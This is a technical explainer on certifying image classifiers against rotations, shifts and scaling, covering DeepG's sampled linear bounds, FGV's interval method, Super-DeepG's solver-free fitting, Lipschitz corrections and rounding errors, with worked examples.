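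Unlike the other operations, shearing gives pixel curves that are straight lines within each region, so the products there should not loosen the bounds. The gap between 12% and 38% therefore probably comes mostly from region borders. Balunović and colleagues designed the rules in the middle column as a baseline for DeepG. Somebody else's rules might do better, but they seem unlikely to close a gap of 76 points.

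The difference persists on larger networks. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 2° and a residual network with 312,000 neurons, DeepG's bounds certified 91.1% of the images and interval bounds certified 1.3%. On a still larger network trained using provable bounds, DeepG's bounds certified 82.2% and interval bounds 77.8%, though that network classified only 40.2% of ordinary images correctly.

Intervals also had no real speed advantage in these tests. Computing DeepG's bounds took 25 seconds on average for the two large networks, and the verifier then took 528 seconds per image on one and 1,652 on the other. When each split takes that long to verify, it makes sense to spend a little more time computing good bounds.

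### Making intervals fast enough to split very finely

*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* introduces FGV, the Fast Geometric Verifier, which passes plain intervals through both the transformation and the network on a graphics processor (GPU). Its bounds are looser than DeepG's for the same range, but both steps are fast enough that FGV can use thousands of times more splits.

Earlier programs computed interval bounds one pixel at a time, because each preimage range touches a different set of original pixels. GPUs are fast only when they apply the same operation to a lot of data at once. FGV gets around this by doing work that looks wasteful:

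1. It computes the preimage range of every pixel of the transformed image at once, in interval arithmetic.
2. For every pair of a transformed pixel and an original pixel, it computes the range of the bilinear weight, max(0, 1 − horizontal distance) × max(0, 1 − vertical distance). For MNIST that makes 784 × 784 pairs, or 614,656 weights. No step has to ask which region a preimage lies in.
3. Typically more than 99% of these weights are zero in larger images. FGV stores only the others, with the row and column of the original pixel and a count of how many weights belong to each transformed pixel.
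4. It multiplies the stored weights by the original pixel values and adds up the products for each transformed pixel.

Only the last step uses the image. The weights depend on the transformation range and the image size, so FGV computes them once and reuses them for every image in the dataset.

The paper works through an example of a 3 × 3 image scaled up or down by at most 2%. The upper left pixel is 0.55, and its neighbours are 0.50 to the right, 0.53 below and 0.49 diagonally. The corner pixel's weight lies in [0.96, 1], the weights of the two direct neighbours in [0, 0.02] and the diagonal neighbour's weight in [0, 0.0004]. Multiplying each value by its weight interval and adding the results bounds the corner pixel to [0.53, 0.57]. The centre pixel does not move under scaling, so its value stays exactly 0.49.

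The upper limit of 0.57 is higher than all four pixel values, which is impossible for a weighted average of them. FGV's algorithm lacks the darkest-and-brightest check that Singh and colleagues use, and this can have a sizeable effect. For MNIST shifts of up to 2 pixels, FGV uses splits of 0.05 by 0.05 pixels. In a uniformly white area, with the preimages inside one region, its formula gives the range [0.90, 1.10] for a pixel that always equals 1. Since a pixel's value changes by at most 1 per pixel of movement in each direction, the true range over such a split is at most 0.10 wide. In the paper's measurements, the widest interval in an image averages 0.181.

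But the error shrinks in proportion to the size of the splits, and FGV can make them very small. Those MNIST shifts need 80 × 80 = 6,400 splits per image, which FGV processes in 0.009 seconds, while DeepG took 368 seconds with coarser splits. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, FGV uses 100,000 splits of 0.0002° each and takes about half a second per image.

This speed comes partly from the hardware and partly from the algorithm. Semantify-NN, an interval tool from 2020 that runs on a CPU, took 33.1 seconds to bound rotations for a batch of 256 MNIST images. FGV took 0.0029 seconds on a GPU and 0.25 seconds on a CPU processing one image at a time.

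FGV certified 89.8% of the 10,000 MNIST test images for shifts of up to 2 pixels, using networks trained on the same kind of interval bounds. In the DeepG comparison, intervals had certified no images on this task. Fine splits are not enough without training on interval bounds. On one CIFAR-10 network, Cohen and colleagues found that FGV's certified rate stopped rising at 23%, however small they made the splits.

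## Fitting a linear bound to sampled transformations

DeepG treats the whole computation of a pixel, from the preimage through interpolation to contrast and brightness, as a single function p(κ), which avoids the precision lost by bounding each step separately. It looks for one linear function below p and one above it. The fit needs only values of p, which DeepG gets by transforming the image at sampled parameters and reading off the pixel, so it works the same way for any transformation. Durand and colleagues use it for camera turns, where the preimage formula contains a division that rotation and scaling by a fixed factor don't have.

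### The best line is the highest one at the centre

Balunović and colleagues define the best lower line on a split as the sound line with the smallest average gap to the pixel curve. In symbols, they choose w and b to minimise

(1/V) ∫ (p(κ) − w·κ − b) dκ, subject to w·κ + b ≤ p(κ) for every κ in the split.

The integral runs over the split, and V is the split's volume (its length, if there is only one parameter). The upper line is the solution to the same problem with the signs reversed.

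The average of a linear function over a box is its value at the centre of the box. If c is the centre, the average gap is therefore

(average of p over the split) − (w·c + b).

The average of p does not depend on the line, so the best lower line is the sound line that is highest at the centre of the split, and the best upper line is the sound line that is lowest there.

This is easy to check on the curve κ² for κ from 0 to 1, which came up as the value of a pixel under a diagonal shift. A sound lower line can be at most 1/4 at κ = 1/2, the height of the curve there, and only the tangent at that point, κ − 1/4, reaches this height without crossing the curve. A sound upper line must be at least 0 at κ = 0 and at least 1 at κ = 1, so it must be at least 1/2 at κ = 1/2, and the line κ achieves that. The two lines differ by 1/4 at the centre, the gap given earlier for the best single lines.

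### From an integral to a linear program

For a real pixel curve, with its kinks and sines and cosines, the condition "for every κ" is hard to handle directly. DeepG replaces it with a condition at N random parameter values κ_1, …, κ_N from the split, and replaces the integral with an average over the same values:

minimise (1/N) Σ (p(κ_i) − w·κ_i − b), subject to w·κ_i + b ≤ p(κ_i) for i = 1, …, N.

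The κ_i and p(κ_i) are now known numbers, and the unknowns w and b appear only in sums and in products with known numbers, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. It has one constraint per sample and d + 1 unknowns for d parameters, so a rotation has two unknowns. Batten and colleagues point out that the problem stays this simple only with a single line on each side. With several lines, the optimization must also determine which line covers which part of the range.

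Each linear program is tiny, but there are many. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, and each value needs a lower and an upper line, so one split takes 6,144 programs. Dividing a rotation range of ±10° into 1° splits brings the total to 122,880 for one image. This was a conference reviewer's only reservation about the otherwise sound method in the paper by Balunović and colleagues, since each program went to Gurobi, a commercial solver, and a search for the largest violation had to follow. The reviewer later accepted the explanation that the network verifier takes so much longer that tight pixel bounds are worth the extra time. The programs are also independent, so a computer can solve many at once.

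### Five angles for one pixel

In the running example of Balunović and colleagues, the split covers angles φ from 0 to π/4 (0.785 radians), and the five angles sampled at random are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. The linear program returns the lower line 1.07 − 0.90φ.

| Angle φ | Pixel value | Line 1.07 − 0.90φ | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
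| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |

One can find this line without a solver. In the sampled problem, the mean of the samples replaces the centre, so the best line is the allowed line that is highest at the mean angle, 0.38. Any allowed line is at most 0.98 at φ = 0.1 and at most 0.44 at φ = 0.7, so at 0.38 it can be no higher than the line through those two points, whose value there is 0.73. That line lies below the other three points, so it is allowed and must be the best. Its slope is (0.44 − 0.98)/0.6 = −0.90, and its value at φ = 0 is 1.07.

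By the same reasoning, the best lower line for any set of samples extends the edge of their lower convex hull that spans the mean angle. The lower convex hull is the chain of straight edges that a string would form if pulled tight around the points from below. Here it has only one edge because the three middle points lie above the line joining the first and last points.

The upper hull of the same five points has four edges, since all five points lie on it. The mean angle of 0.38 falls between 0.2 and 0.4, and the edge there gives the upper line 1.02 − 0.25φ. If the random angles had been slightly larger, with a mean just above 0.4, the fit would have used the next edge and given the line 1.44 − 1.30φ, which is five times as steep. The average gap would have been nearly the same, because the two lines are less than 0.01 apart at the true centre of the split, 0.393. The fit switches edges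 only when the mean passes a corner of the hull, where the two edges have the same height.

The lower line is not sound, because at φ = 0 it gives 1.07 and no pixel value can exceed 1. It stays above 1 up to 0.078 radians, or about 4.5 degrees. The line is probably also too high at the other end of the range. Between 0.5 and 0.7 radians it falls by only 0.90 per radian, while the pixel's value falls by 1.75. If the value keeps falling at that rate until π/4, the line ends up about 0.07 above it.

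Both errors lie outside the outermost samples. The sampled values appear to lie on a concave curve, for which a line through the two end points of the range is a sound lower bound, but the five random angles included neither end point. DeepG corrects the line by lowering it to 0.97 − 0.90φ. This doesn't change the slope, so a poor slope from the fit remains in the final bound.

### Finding the line without a solver

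Super-DeepG, the verifier the Airbus and ONERA researchers published in 2026, solves the same sampled problem by trying every line that could be the best. This works because the best line always touches at least one sample. If a line lay strictly below every sample, with a smallest gap of δ, raising it by δ/2 would keep it below them all and reduce the average gap by δ/2, so it could not be the best.

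For a single parameter, let the line touch sample j, with pixel value p_j. It can still turn around that point. If m is the mean of the sampled parameters, turning changes the average gap by the change in slope times (κ_j − m). So if the touched sample lies to the right of the mean, the smallest allowed slope is best, and if it lies to the left, the largest is best. The other samples limit the slope. Write

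s_jk = (p_k − p_j)/(κ_k − κ_j)

for the slope from sample j to sample k. To stay below the samples on the left of j, the line needs a slope of at least the largest s_jk among them. To stay below those on the right, it needs a slope of at most the smallest s_jk among them. The best slope through sample j is then

- the largest s_jk over the samples to the left of j, if κ_j ≥ m;
- the smallest s_jk over the samples to the right of j, if κ_j < m.

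If the lower limit on the slope is above the upper limit, no allowed line touches sample j, and the program drops it. In the running example this leaves two of the five samples:

| Line touches the sample at | Slope at least | Slope at most | Best slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | no limit | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| 0.2 | −0.10 | −1.06 | impossible |
| 0.4 | −0.20 | −1.60 | impossible |
| 0.5 | −0.48 | −1.75 | impossible |
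| 0.7 | −0.90 | no limit | −0.90 |

Both remaining candidates are the line that the solver found.

With d parameters, the line becomes a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent, and some best solution touches d + 1 samples. This is because the allowed combinations of w and b form a region with flat sides, and a linear program of this kind has at least one best solution at a corner of the region, where d + 1 constraints hold exactly. The samples have to be in general position, so that with two parameters, the three touched samples do not lie on one line. Super-DeepG computes the plane through every group of d + 1 samples, discards those that lie above any other sample, and keeps the remaining plane with the smallest average gap. Ten samples give 45 pairs for one parameter and 120 triples for two, and the number grows quickly with more samples or parameters.

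Trying every group suits a graphics processor. Computing the slopes for a group requires inverting a small matrix of differences between the sampled parameters. This matrix is the same for every pixel, so it is inverted only once per group for the whole image, and the rest is multiplication by the pixel values. A general solver would go through a separate sequence of steps for each pixel.

Super-DeepG solves the same problem as DeepG, so with the same samples it reaches the same smallest average gap. The two programs can still return different lines when several lines achieve that gap.

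### What "asymptotically optimal" promises

Balunović and colleagues describe their bounds as asymptotically optimal, in the sense of their Theorem 1. DeepG stops searching for the largest violation once its answer is correct to within a chosen tolerance, so it may lower the line by up to that much more than necessary. By Theorem 1, for any δ > 0, if DeepG uses enough samples, then with high probability the average gap of the corrected lower line differs from the smallest possible average gap by less than δ plus the tolerance. The same holds for upper lines.

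The theorem should hold because the sample average approaches the integral as the number of samples grows. Since the pixel curve has limited slope, a line that stays below it at closely spaced points can't be far above it in between. The guarantee holds only with high probability because random samples could all land in one corner of the split.

The theorem compares DeepG's line only with other single lines on the same split, and even the best single line can fit poorly. For κ², the best lower line has an average gap of 1/12. For the one-pixel white stroke described earlier, no pair of lines leaves a smaller gap than the constants 0 and 1. DeepG can't get below either gap by taking more samples.

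Many lines may also share the smallest average gap. Suppose a black stroke on a white background shifts sideways by κ, from −1 to 1, so that the pixel's value is |κ|. Any sound lower line is at most 0 at κ = 0, the centre of the split, and every line w·κ with w between −1 and 1 is sound and reaches 0 there. These lines all have an average gap of 1/2, but the line with w = −1 is tight on the left half, the line with w = 1 is tight on the right half, and the constant line is tight only at the centre. Which line the fit returns therefore depends on where the random samples fall.

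The objective does not depend on the network, and Durand and colleagues describe such bounds as optimal "irrespective of the downstream robustness task". One set of bounds for an image therefore works for every network. But for a particular network, a line with a larger average gap may let a verifier prove much more.

Suppose the image shifts diagonally by κ pixels, where κ is between 0 and 1. One pixel has the value κ² and another has the value κ. Linear bounds describe the second pixel exactly. Let the margin of a simple classifier be the first pixel minus 1.6 times the second, plus 0.7. The true margin, κ² − 1.6κ + 0.7, is smallest at κ = 0.8, where it is 0.06, so the classifier is right for every shift.

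| Lower line for κ² | Average gap | Lower limit on the margin | Proved? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| κ − 0.25 (smallest average gap) | 0.083 | −0.15 | no |
| 1.6κ − 0.64 (tangent at κ = 0.8) | 0.173 | 0.06 | yes |

The tangent at 0.8 has twice the average gap, but it is exact at the shift where the margin is smallest. A method that adapted its lines to the network could find this tangent, but it would have to refit the lines for each network. Splitting the range at 0.5 and using the line with the smallest average gap on each half also gives a positive margin here. On narrow subranges, the sound lines that fit well are similar, so the choice of objective matters less.

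### How many samples are enough

Balunović and colleagues tested how fast their bounds approach the best possible ones, using a rotation of up to 2° either way combined with scaling of up to 5%. In the table, "distance" is the average distance between the lower and upper bounds, and the time is how long they took to compute.

| Samples | Tolerance | Distance | Certified | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
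| 100 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 54.8% | 1.1 s |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 96.5% | 1.2 s |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 97.8% | 4.9 s |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.005 | 98.2% | 46.1 s |

Nearly all the improvement comes between the top two rows, which use the same number of samples and differ only in tolerance. Tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 42 percentage points and takes a tenth of a second longer. Later rows change the samples and the tolerance together, so the table doesn't separate their effects. The extra samples might contribute almost nothing, because the tighter tolerance alone could explain the gain. Each bound can be too loose by as much as the tolerance, so going from 0.01 to 0.001 could reduce the distance between the two bounds by up to 0.018, and the measured drop was 0.004.

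At the setting in the second row, the method of Balunović and colleagues certifies almost as many images as at the setting in the last row, in about a fortieth of the time. A verifier has no need to run at the slower setting, so another reviewer of the paper seems too harsh in taking the 46 seconds in the last row as a sign that the method would not scale.

Super-DeepG's experiments did vary the number of samples separately. They cover 100 test images in each setting, and the times include the network verifier.

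| Images and transformation | Width of each split | Certified, many samples | Certified, 10 samples | Time per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 6° | 86 (1,000 samples) | 86 | 1.14 s → 0.13 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 1° | 65 (1,000 samples) | 65 | 7.58 s → 1.90 s |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±1% | 1% | 75 (1,000 samples) | 75 | 0.83 s → 0.20 s |
| CIFAR-10, shearing ±2% | 2% | 69 (100 samples) | 69 | 0.71 s → 0.18 s |

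Cutting the number of samples from 1,000 to 10 in the first three settings, and from 100 to 10 in the last, did not reduce the number of images certified. For MNIST rotations with splits of half a degree, the certified rate was the same for every number of samples tried.

Simple estimates suggest why ten samples work, even for a curve that can have peaks and kinks. Where the curve is smooth, the most a fitted line can violate the bound between two neighbouring samples shrinks with the square of their spacing. For κ² and ten evenly spaced samples from 0 to 1, the fitted lower line is κ − 0.247, which is at most 0.003 too high. Lowering it by that amount gives κ − 0.25, the best lower line, so another 990 samples would not improve the result.

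Where the curve has a kink, the error shrinks only in proportion to the sample spacing. In a 6° split, the preimage of the corner pixel of an MNIST image moves about two pixels, so ten evenly spaced samples are 0.22 pixels apart along its path. If that path crosses a thin black line at right angles, the curve can dip below the fitted line by at most 0.11 between two samples. This error is noticeable, but it is an upper limit for the fastest-moving pixel, and the preimages of most pixels travel a shorter distance over less contrast. With 1° splits, the limit falls to about 0.02.

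## Making the fitted bound sound with a Lipschitz constant

A fitted lower line w·κ + b lies on or below the pixel curve at the sampled parameters, but it may rise above the curve anywhere else. The violation function measures by how much:

f(κ) = w·κ + b − p(κ).

The lower bound w·κ + b is false wherever f(κ) = w·κ + b − p(κ) is positive. If f never exceeds M in the split, then w·κ + b − M ≤ p(κ) there, so lowering the line by M makes it sound. For an upper line, the violation is p(κ) minus the line, and the program raises the line by an upper bound on this difference.

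M must be at least the maximum of f. If it is larger, the bound is still sound, but the line is lower than necessary by the difference.

In the running example of Balunović and colleagues, f(φ) = 1.07 − 0.90φ − p(φ) for angles from 0 to π/4. Their search for the maximum of f, run with a tolerance of 0.02, returns 0.08 and guarantees that the true maximum is between 0.08 and 0.10. Lowering the fitted line by 0.10 gives the sound line 0.97 − 0.90φ. This shifts the whole line, so a violation near one end of the range loosens the bound at every angle. At 0.1 and 0.7 radians, where the fitted line touched the curve, the corrected line is 0.10 below it.

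### Searching for the largest violation

No formula gives the maximum of f, and testing more parameters can't rule out a larger value between them. A Lipschitz constant can. If f cannot change by more than L per unit of κ, one value of f limits all the values near it. In an interval of width h with centre c, no point is further than h/2 from the centre, so

f(κ) ≤ f(c) + L·h/2.

With several parameters, each has its own width h_m and slope limit G_m, and the added term becomes ½(G₁h₁ + … + G_d h_d).

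Applying this once to the whole split usually gives a limit too loose to be useful. In the running example, the preimage moves at 2.55 pixels per radian, so the pixel curve's slope is at most 2.55 × √2, or about 3.6. Adding the line's slope of 0.9 gives L = 4.5. Since f is about −0.20 at the centre, its upper limit is −0.20 + 4.5 × 0.39, or about 1.6, although the pixel only ranges from 0 to 1.

The limit improves when the interval is shorter, so Balunović and colleagues cut the split into search cells and spend their effort on the cells that might contain the maximum:

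1. Compute f at the centre of the whole split, and the upper limit that follows from it.
2. Take the cell with the highest upper limit from a priority queue, a list that always hands out its highest entry first, and cut it into two or more smaller cells.
3. Compute f at the centre of each new cell, a slope limit for that cell alone, and the resulting upper limit. Remember the largest centre value found so far, f_max.
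4. Put a new cell into the queue only if its upper limit exceeds f_max + ε, where ε is the tolerance. Discard it otherwise.
5. Stop when no cell in the queue has an upper limit above f_max + ε.

At the end, every part of the split lies in a cell whose upper limit is at most f_max + ε, so f cannot exceed this number anywhere. The true maximum is at least f_max, because f takes that value at one of the centres. The final bound is therefore too low by at most ε.

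This example can be worked by hand because the pixel's value under a diagonal shift is κ², for κ from 0 to 1. Samples at 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give the lower line κ − 0.24, which lies above the curve between 0.4 and 0.6. The violation function is κ − 0.24 − κ², and its slope is 1 − 2κ. The table shows the search with ε = 0.01 over the left half of the range, and the right half mirrors it.

| Search cell | f at the centre | Slope limit | Upper limit on f | What happens |
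| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | 0.010 | 1 | 0.510 | cut |
| 0 to 0.5 | −0.053 | 1 | 0.198 | cut |
| 0 to 0.25 | −0.131 | 1 | −0.006 | discarded |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.006 | 0.5 | 0.057 | cut |
| 0.25 to 0.375 | −0.025 | 0.5 | 0.006 | discarded |
| 0.375 to 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.25 | 0.022 | cut |
| 0.375 to 0.4375 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.009 | discarded |
| 0.4375 to 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.125 | 0.013 | discarded |

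The maximum, 0.01, happens to be at the first centre, so the search only has to show that no other cell can exceed 0.02. That takes 15 evaluations of f over the whole range. The corrected line is κ − 0.26, which is 0.01 below the best possible line.

DeepG has a shortcut that would end this search after the first cut. On the left half, the slope 1 − 2κ is never negative, so f is largest at the right end of the cell, and evaluating f there gives the cell's maximum. With several parameters, the same shortcut removes one dimension of a cell whenever the slope in that direction does not change sign there.

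When a cell has several parameters, DeepG multiplies each side's length by the slope limit in that direction and cuts the side with the largest product. For example, a side of length 0.05 with a slope limit of 20 adds 0.5 to the upper limit, while a side of length 0.1 with a slope limit of 2 adds only 0.1, so the shorter side is the better one to cut.

Later programs changed the details. For a single parameter, Durand and colleagues evaluate f at the two ends of a cell, κ₁ and κ₂, instead of at its centre. Adding the Lipschitz inequalities for the two ends and halving the sum gives

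f(κ) ≤ ½[f(κ₁) + f(κ₂) + L(κ₂ − κ₁)].

In the first row of the table, this gives 0.26 instead of 0.51, because f is −0.24 at both ends. Where f dips in the middle of a cell, the centre formula gives a tighter bound. They also cut the range before the first step of the search. For rotations of MNIST digits over a 5-degree range, their program needed 17.5 steps on average, and the 2024 program of Batten and colleagues needed 124. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 35.5 and 124.

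### Slope limits from interval arithmetic

The slope of f is w minus the slope of the pixel curve. DeepG bounds this slope over a whole cell by computing the derivative of f with the chain rule, using ranges in place of numbers. It first bounds where the preimage can be. It then bounds how fast the preimage moves and how fast the original image's brightness changes in that area, and multiplies and adds the ranges.

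For the pixel at (10, 10) and angles from 0° to 10°, interval arithmetic earlier put the second coordinate of the preimage between 8.11 and 10. Under rotation, this coordinate is also the preimage's horizontal speed in pixels per radian. If the image around there brightens to the right by 0 to 0.5 per pixel and does not change vertically, the slope of the pixel curve is between 0 and 5 per radian. If the fitted line has a slope of 2, the slope of f is between −3 and 2, so 3 is a Lipschitz constant for f.

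Durand and colleagues use a simpler formula for one parameter. It adds the absolute slope of the line, the largest horizontal brightness change times the largest horizontal speed, and the same product for the vertical direction. In the example it gives 2 + 5 = 7. Both limits are valid, but the search has to divide the range more finely with 7 than with 3.

Earlier tools used interval arithmetic to bound pixel values directly and got poor bounds. It is no more precise here, but the imprecision does much less harm, because a slope limit twice as large as necessary only slows the search, and the final line is still at most ε too low. The slope limits also tighten as the cells shrink, since a small cell's preimages reach fewer interpolation regions.

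### Why kinks do no harm

The pixel curve's slope is undefined at its kinks on the region borders, but the steepest slope elsewhere, L, is still a valid Lipschitz constant. With one parameter, the curve is smooth between neighbouring kinks, so f changes by at most L times the distance between any two points on the same piece. Since f is continuous, the changes over successive pieces add up to at most L times the total distance. For the one-pixel white stroke, the slope jumps at the peak, but the value never changes faster than 1 per pixel of shift.

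The argument fails if the value itself jumps. Pei and colleagues' transformation program rounds preimages to whole pixels, which causes such jumps, so it has no Lipschitz constant. A large camera turn can also make the value discontinuous, because the preimage formula divides by zero at a certain angle.

The case of several parameters needs more care because a path can run along a kink for its whole length. For example, if an image can shift both vertically and sideways, one path is to shift it up with no sideways shift. The preimage then slides along the border between two columns of regions. The sideways slope can jump at every point of this path, so f may have no full gradient anywhere on it.

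Batten and colleagues prove in their Proposition 3 that a valid constant for each parameter is the largest absolute slope of f in that parameter's direction, over all points where f is differentiable. Their proof restricts f to a straight path between two points, which gives a function of one variable. That function is Lipschitz too, so by Rademacher's theorem its kinks have total length zero, and integrating its slope gives the total change. If the path runs along a kink of f, a lemma from earlier work shows that the slope along the path is still no larger than the largest slope in that direction at the differentiable points.

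The maximum has to include every interpolation region that the preimage can reach. For example, a preimage may spend most of a search cell in a uniformly white area, then enter a region beside a black stroke in the last tenth of a pixel of its path, where the pixel value falls from 1 to 0.9. A program that used only the region around the cell's centre would compute a slope of zero and treat the pixel value as constant at 1. It could then return a lower line that is 0.1 too high at the end of the cell.

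### One pass over a fixed grid

DeepG's search decides what to do next from what it has just found, and it does so separately for each pixel. Graphics processors are poor at such work, so Super-DeepG uses a fixed grid. It divides the split into N equal search cells, evaluates f at all the centres at once, and takes the largest value plus L·width/(2N), where "width" is the width of the whole split. The second term is at most ε if

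N ≥ L·width/(2ε).

The grid wastes evaluations on cells that the search would have discarded early. In the κ² example, where L and the width are both 1, the rule requires 50 cells, while the search needed 15 evaluations. The largest centre value on the grid is 0.0099, so the line goes down by 0.0199. Cohen and colleagues tighten this correction by computing a separate slope limit for each cell. In the example, that reduces it to 0.0103, because f is almost flat in the cells near the maximum.

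For their comparison with DeepG, Cohen and colleagues took L from the steepest pixel in all the test images and set N by the rule. For rotation, the values of N in their paper are slightly smaller than the rule requires:

| Images and split | L per radian | ε | N by the rule | N in the paper | L·width/(2N) with the paper's N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 1° | 29.00 | 0.001 | 254 | 247 | 0.00102 |
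| MNIST, 6° | 29.00 | 0.0001 | 15,185 | 14,500 | 0.000105 |
| CIFAR-10, 1° | 22.20 | 0.0001 | 1,938 | 1,887 | 0.000103 |

One degree is 0.01745 radians, so the first row needs at least 253.07 cells. The paper's numbers match widths rounded to 0.017 radians for 1° and 0.1 radians for 6°. The correction therefore exceeds the intended tolerance by 2 to 5%, and the bounds are looser by that excess. They stay sound because the formula subtracts L·width/(2N) for the N used. A program that always subtracted ε = 0.001 would subtract up to 0.00002 too little in the first row.

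The value L = 29 is plausible for an MNIST image. Neither brightness derivative can exceed 1, so the slope of a pixel curve under rotation is at most |u| + |v|, where (u, v) is the preimage. That sum is at most r√2, where r is the distance from the image centre, which gives 27 for the corner of a 28 × 28 image. The violation function can be steeper than the pixel curve because its slope also includes that of the fitted line. The corners of MNIST images are black, so the steepest pixel in practice must be closer to the centre, and the line's slope probably accounts for a good part of the 29.

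Most pixels need a much smaller correction. For a pixel with L = 3, it is only 0.0001 on the same grid. With 1° splits, raising N from 250 to 14,500 certified no additional MNIST images, because 98% were already certified at N = 250 and no more than 98% were classified correctly.

A grid with N cells in each of d directions has N^d cells, so the computation grows quickly as parameters are added. With 250 cells per direction, each pixel needs 62,500 evaluations for two parameters and about 15.6 million for three.

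### When the constant is too small

The correction guarantees a sound bound only if L is an upper limit on the slope. If a program computes too small a value for L, its output doesn't look wrong, because the bounds get tighter and the certified rate rises or stays the same.

When Durand and colleagues rebuilt the 2024 program of Batten and colleagues for camera motion, they added parameter values missing from its list of places where the slope might be steepest. A program that uses such a list instead of interval arithmetic must include every point where the preimage's speed can peak. For a pixel 10 pixels directly above the centre, the preimage's horizontal speed at the angle φ is 10 cos φ. From −30° to 30°, the speed is 8.66 at both ends and 10 in the middle, so a program that checked only the ends would get a limit 13% too low.

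Half-pixel corrections also make the gradients exact. A program that places the image centre half a pixel off computes slightly wrong speeds. It may also look up the brightness change in the neighbouring region, and could then miss an edge altogether.

On 23 April 2026, Durand and colleagues made a further correction to their code, adding the fitted line's slope to the Lipschitz constant. The derivation in their paper's published supplement already included this term, so the error was only in the code. Omitting the term does no harm where the line and the curve rise or fall together, because f then changes more slowly than the steeper of the two, but it matters where the line rises while the curve falls.

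On a uniform grid, omitting the slope can make the bound wrong by at most |w|·width/(2N). For a 1° MNIST split with N = 247, this error is at most about 0.001, or a quarter of one grey level in an 8-bit image. The error could be larger in a search like DeepG's, which discards some cells while they are still wide.

Testing did not catch the omission. Durand and colleagues checked their constants by sampling the pixel curve densely and comparing the slopes between neighbouring samples with the computed limits. This is a good way to find a constant that is too small, but it can't prove that one is large enough, since the steepest point may lie between samples. It also can't reveal a missing term that comes from the line, because it tests only the pixel curve. Before making any changes, they had checked that their version reproduced the 2024 program's results bit for bit at several stages. That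 rules out new mistakes in those stages, but not mistakes already in the 2024 program.

Cohen and colleagues took their Lipschitz code from the same 2024 program, and their paper appeared five days after the April correction. Their constants suggest that they included the line's slope in L. For CIFAR-10 images scaled by up to 1% either way, they list L = 50.67, while the pixel curve alone can't be steeper than about 32. The constants don't show whether their code had the other corrections.

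None of this shows that any earlier certificate is false. The computed limit often exceeds the true slope by more than the missing amount, and then the pixel bound is still sound. Even a bound that is wrong by 0.001 at a few angles would rarely change the network's answer, because most certificates leave some margin. But a certificate computed with too small a constant isn't a proof, however likely it is to be true, and needs to be recomputed with the corrected program. The 2019 results of DeepG come from separate code that uses interval arithmetic for the slopes, so these corrections don't apply to them.

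A programmer might also forget to subtract the tolerance ε. In the running example, this would give the line 0.99 − 0.90φ, which may be up to 0.02 too high. Subtracting ε twice keeps the bound sound but makes it slightly looser. This would happen to a programmer who followed both the pseudocode and the text in the paper by Balunović and colleagues, because the pseudocode already returns f_max + ε and the text subtracts ε separately.

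Durand and colleagues allow at most 5,000 steps in their benchmark runs. If a search stops at such a limit, f_max + ε is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound, and the safe correction is the highest upper bound still in the queue.

### Rounding

The formulas above ignore rounding, and ignoring it has led to false certificates in network verification. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims for an ordinary pretrained network. They also built networks that made an incomplete verifier return wrong results. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports a stronger attack, which starts from unaltered test images and finds misclassified images within the certified distance. The paper suggests computing certificates in interval arithmetic that accounts for rounding,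 as Singh and colleagues do in their network analysis.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) points out that rounding affects both the network's computation and the certifier's. Its method keeps the Lipschitz constant for exact arithmetic and separately bounds how far the rounded outputs can be from the exact ones, at the certified input and at every input near it. This only slightly reduced the share of images that were both certified and correctly classified on all the models tested except the CIFAR-10 ones. The constant is the network's rather than a pixel curve's, but bounding the rounding error separately would also work for pixel bounds.

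Rounding errors in pixel bounds are small. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers around 13.5 are about a millionth apart, so each rounding shifts a preimage near the corner of an MNIST image by around a millionth of a pixel. The pixel's value then changes by about as much. A few such errors are negligible beside a tolerance of 0.001, though less so beside the 0.00001 that Balunović and colleagues used in their most precise test. The tolerance doesn't cover these errors, because the true violation can be as large as f_max + ε. Widening every bound by another 0.00001 would cover them and make the bounds only slightly looser.

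The image format can cause a much larger rounding error. If the software that rotates the image stores the result with 256 grey levels before passing it to the network, each pixel can change by up to 0.002, which is twice the tolerance of 0.001. Bounds on the exact interpolated value do not cover this change, so a certificate for such software needs pixel bounds that are wider by 0.002 on each side.

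## Splitting the parameter range and using several linear pieces

If the pixel curve has a peak in the middle of the parameter range, even the best single linear bounds leave a wide gap that neither more samples nor a more exact correction can close. The program then has to split the range into parts. It can do this in several ways, which require very different amounts of computation.

Each split needs its own pixel bounds and its own run of the network verifier. Search cells need a few evaluations of the pixel curve and no verifier runs, but they only make the correction more exact. A piece is one line of a piecewise linear bound, which takes the highest of several lines as a lower bound or the lowest of several lines as an upper bound. The verifier handles all the pieces in one run, but each extra line adds a constraint to the problem it solves.

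### A white pixel passing by

Take an image that is black except for one white pixel, and shift it to the right by δ, from 0 to 2 pixels. The next pixel to the right starts out black, turns white at δ = 1 and is black again at δ = 2. Bilinear interpolation gives it the value

p(δ) = max(0, 1 − |δ − 1|),

whose graph is a tent with straight sides.

The white stroke described earlier gives the same curve, and the best single lines are again the constants 0 and 1. Their gap over this range is 2, the same as for an interval bound.

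More search cells would tighten the bound by at most the search tolerance. Suppose the program samples the shifts 0.2, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.8, so the fitted upper line is the constant 0.8. The first cell is centred at δ = 1, where the program finds a violation of 0.2 and raises the line to 1, plus at most the tolerance.

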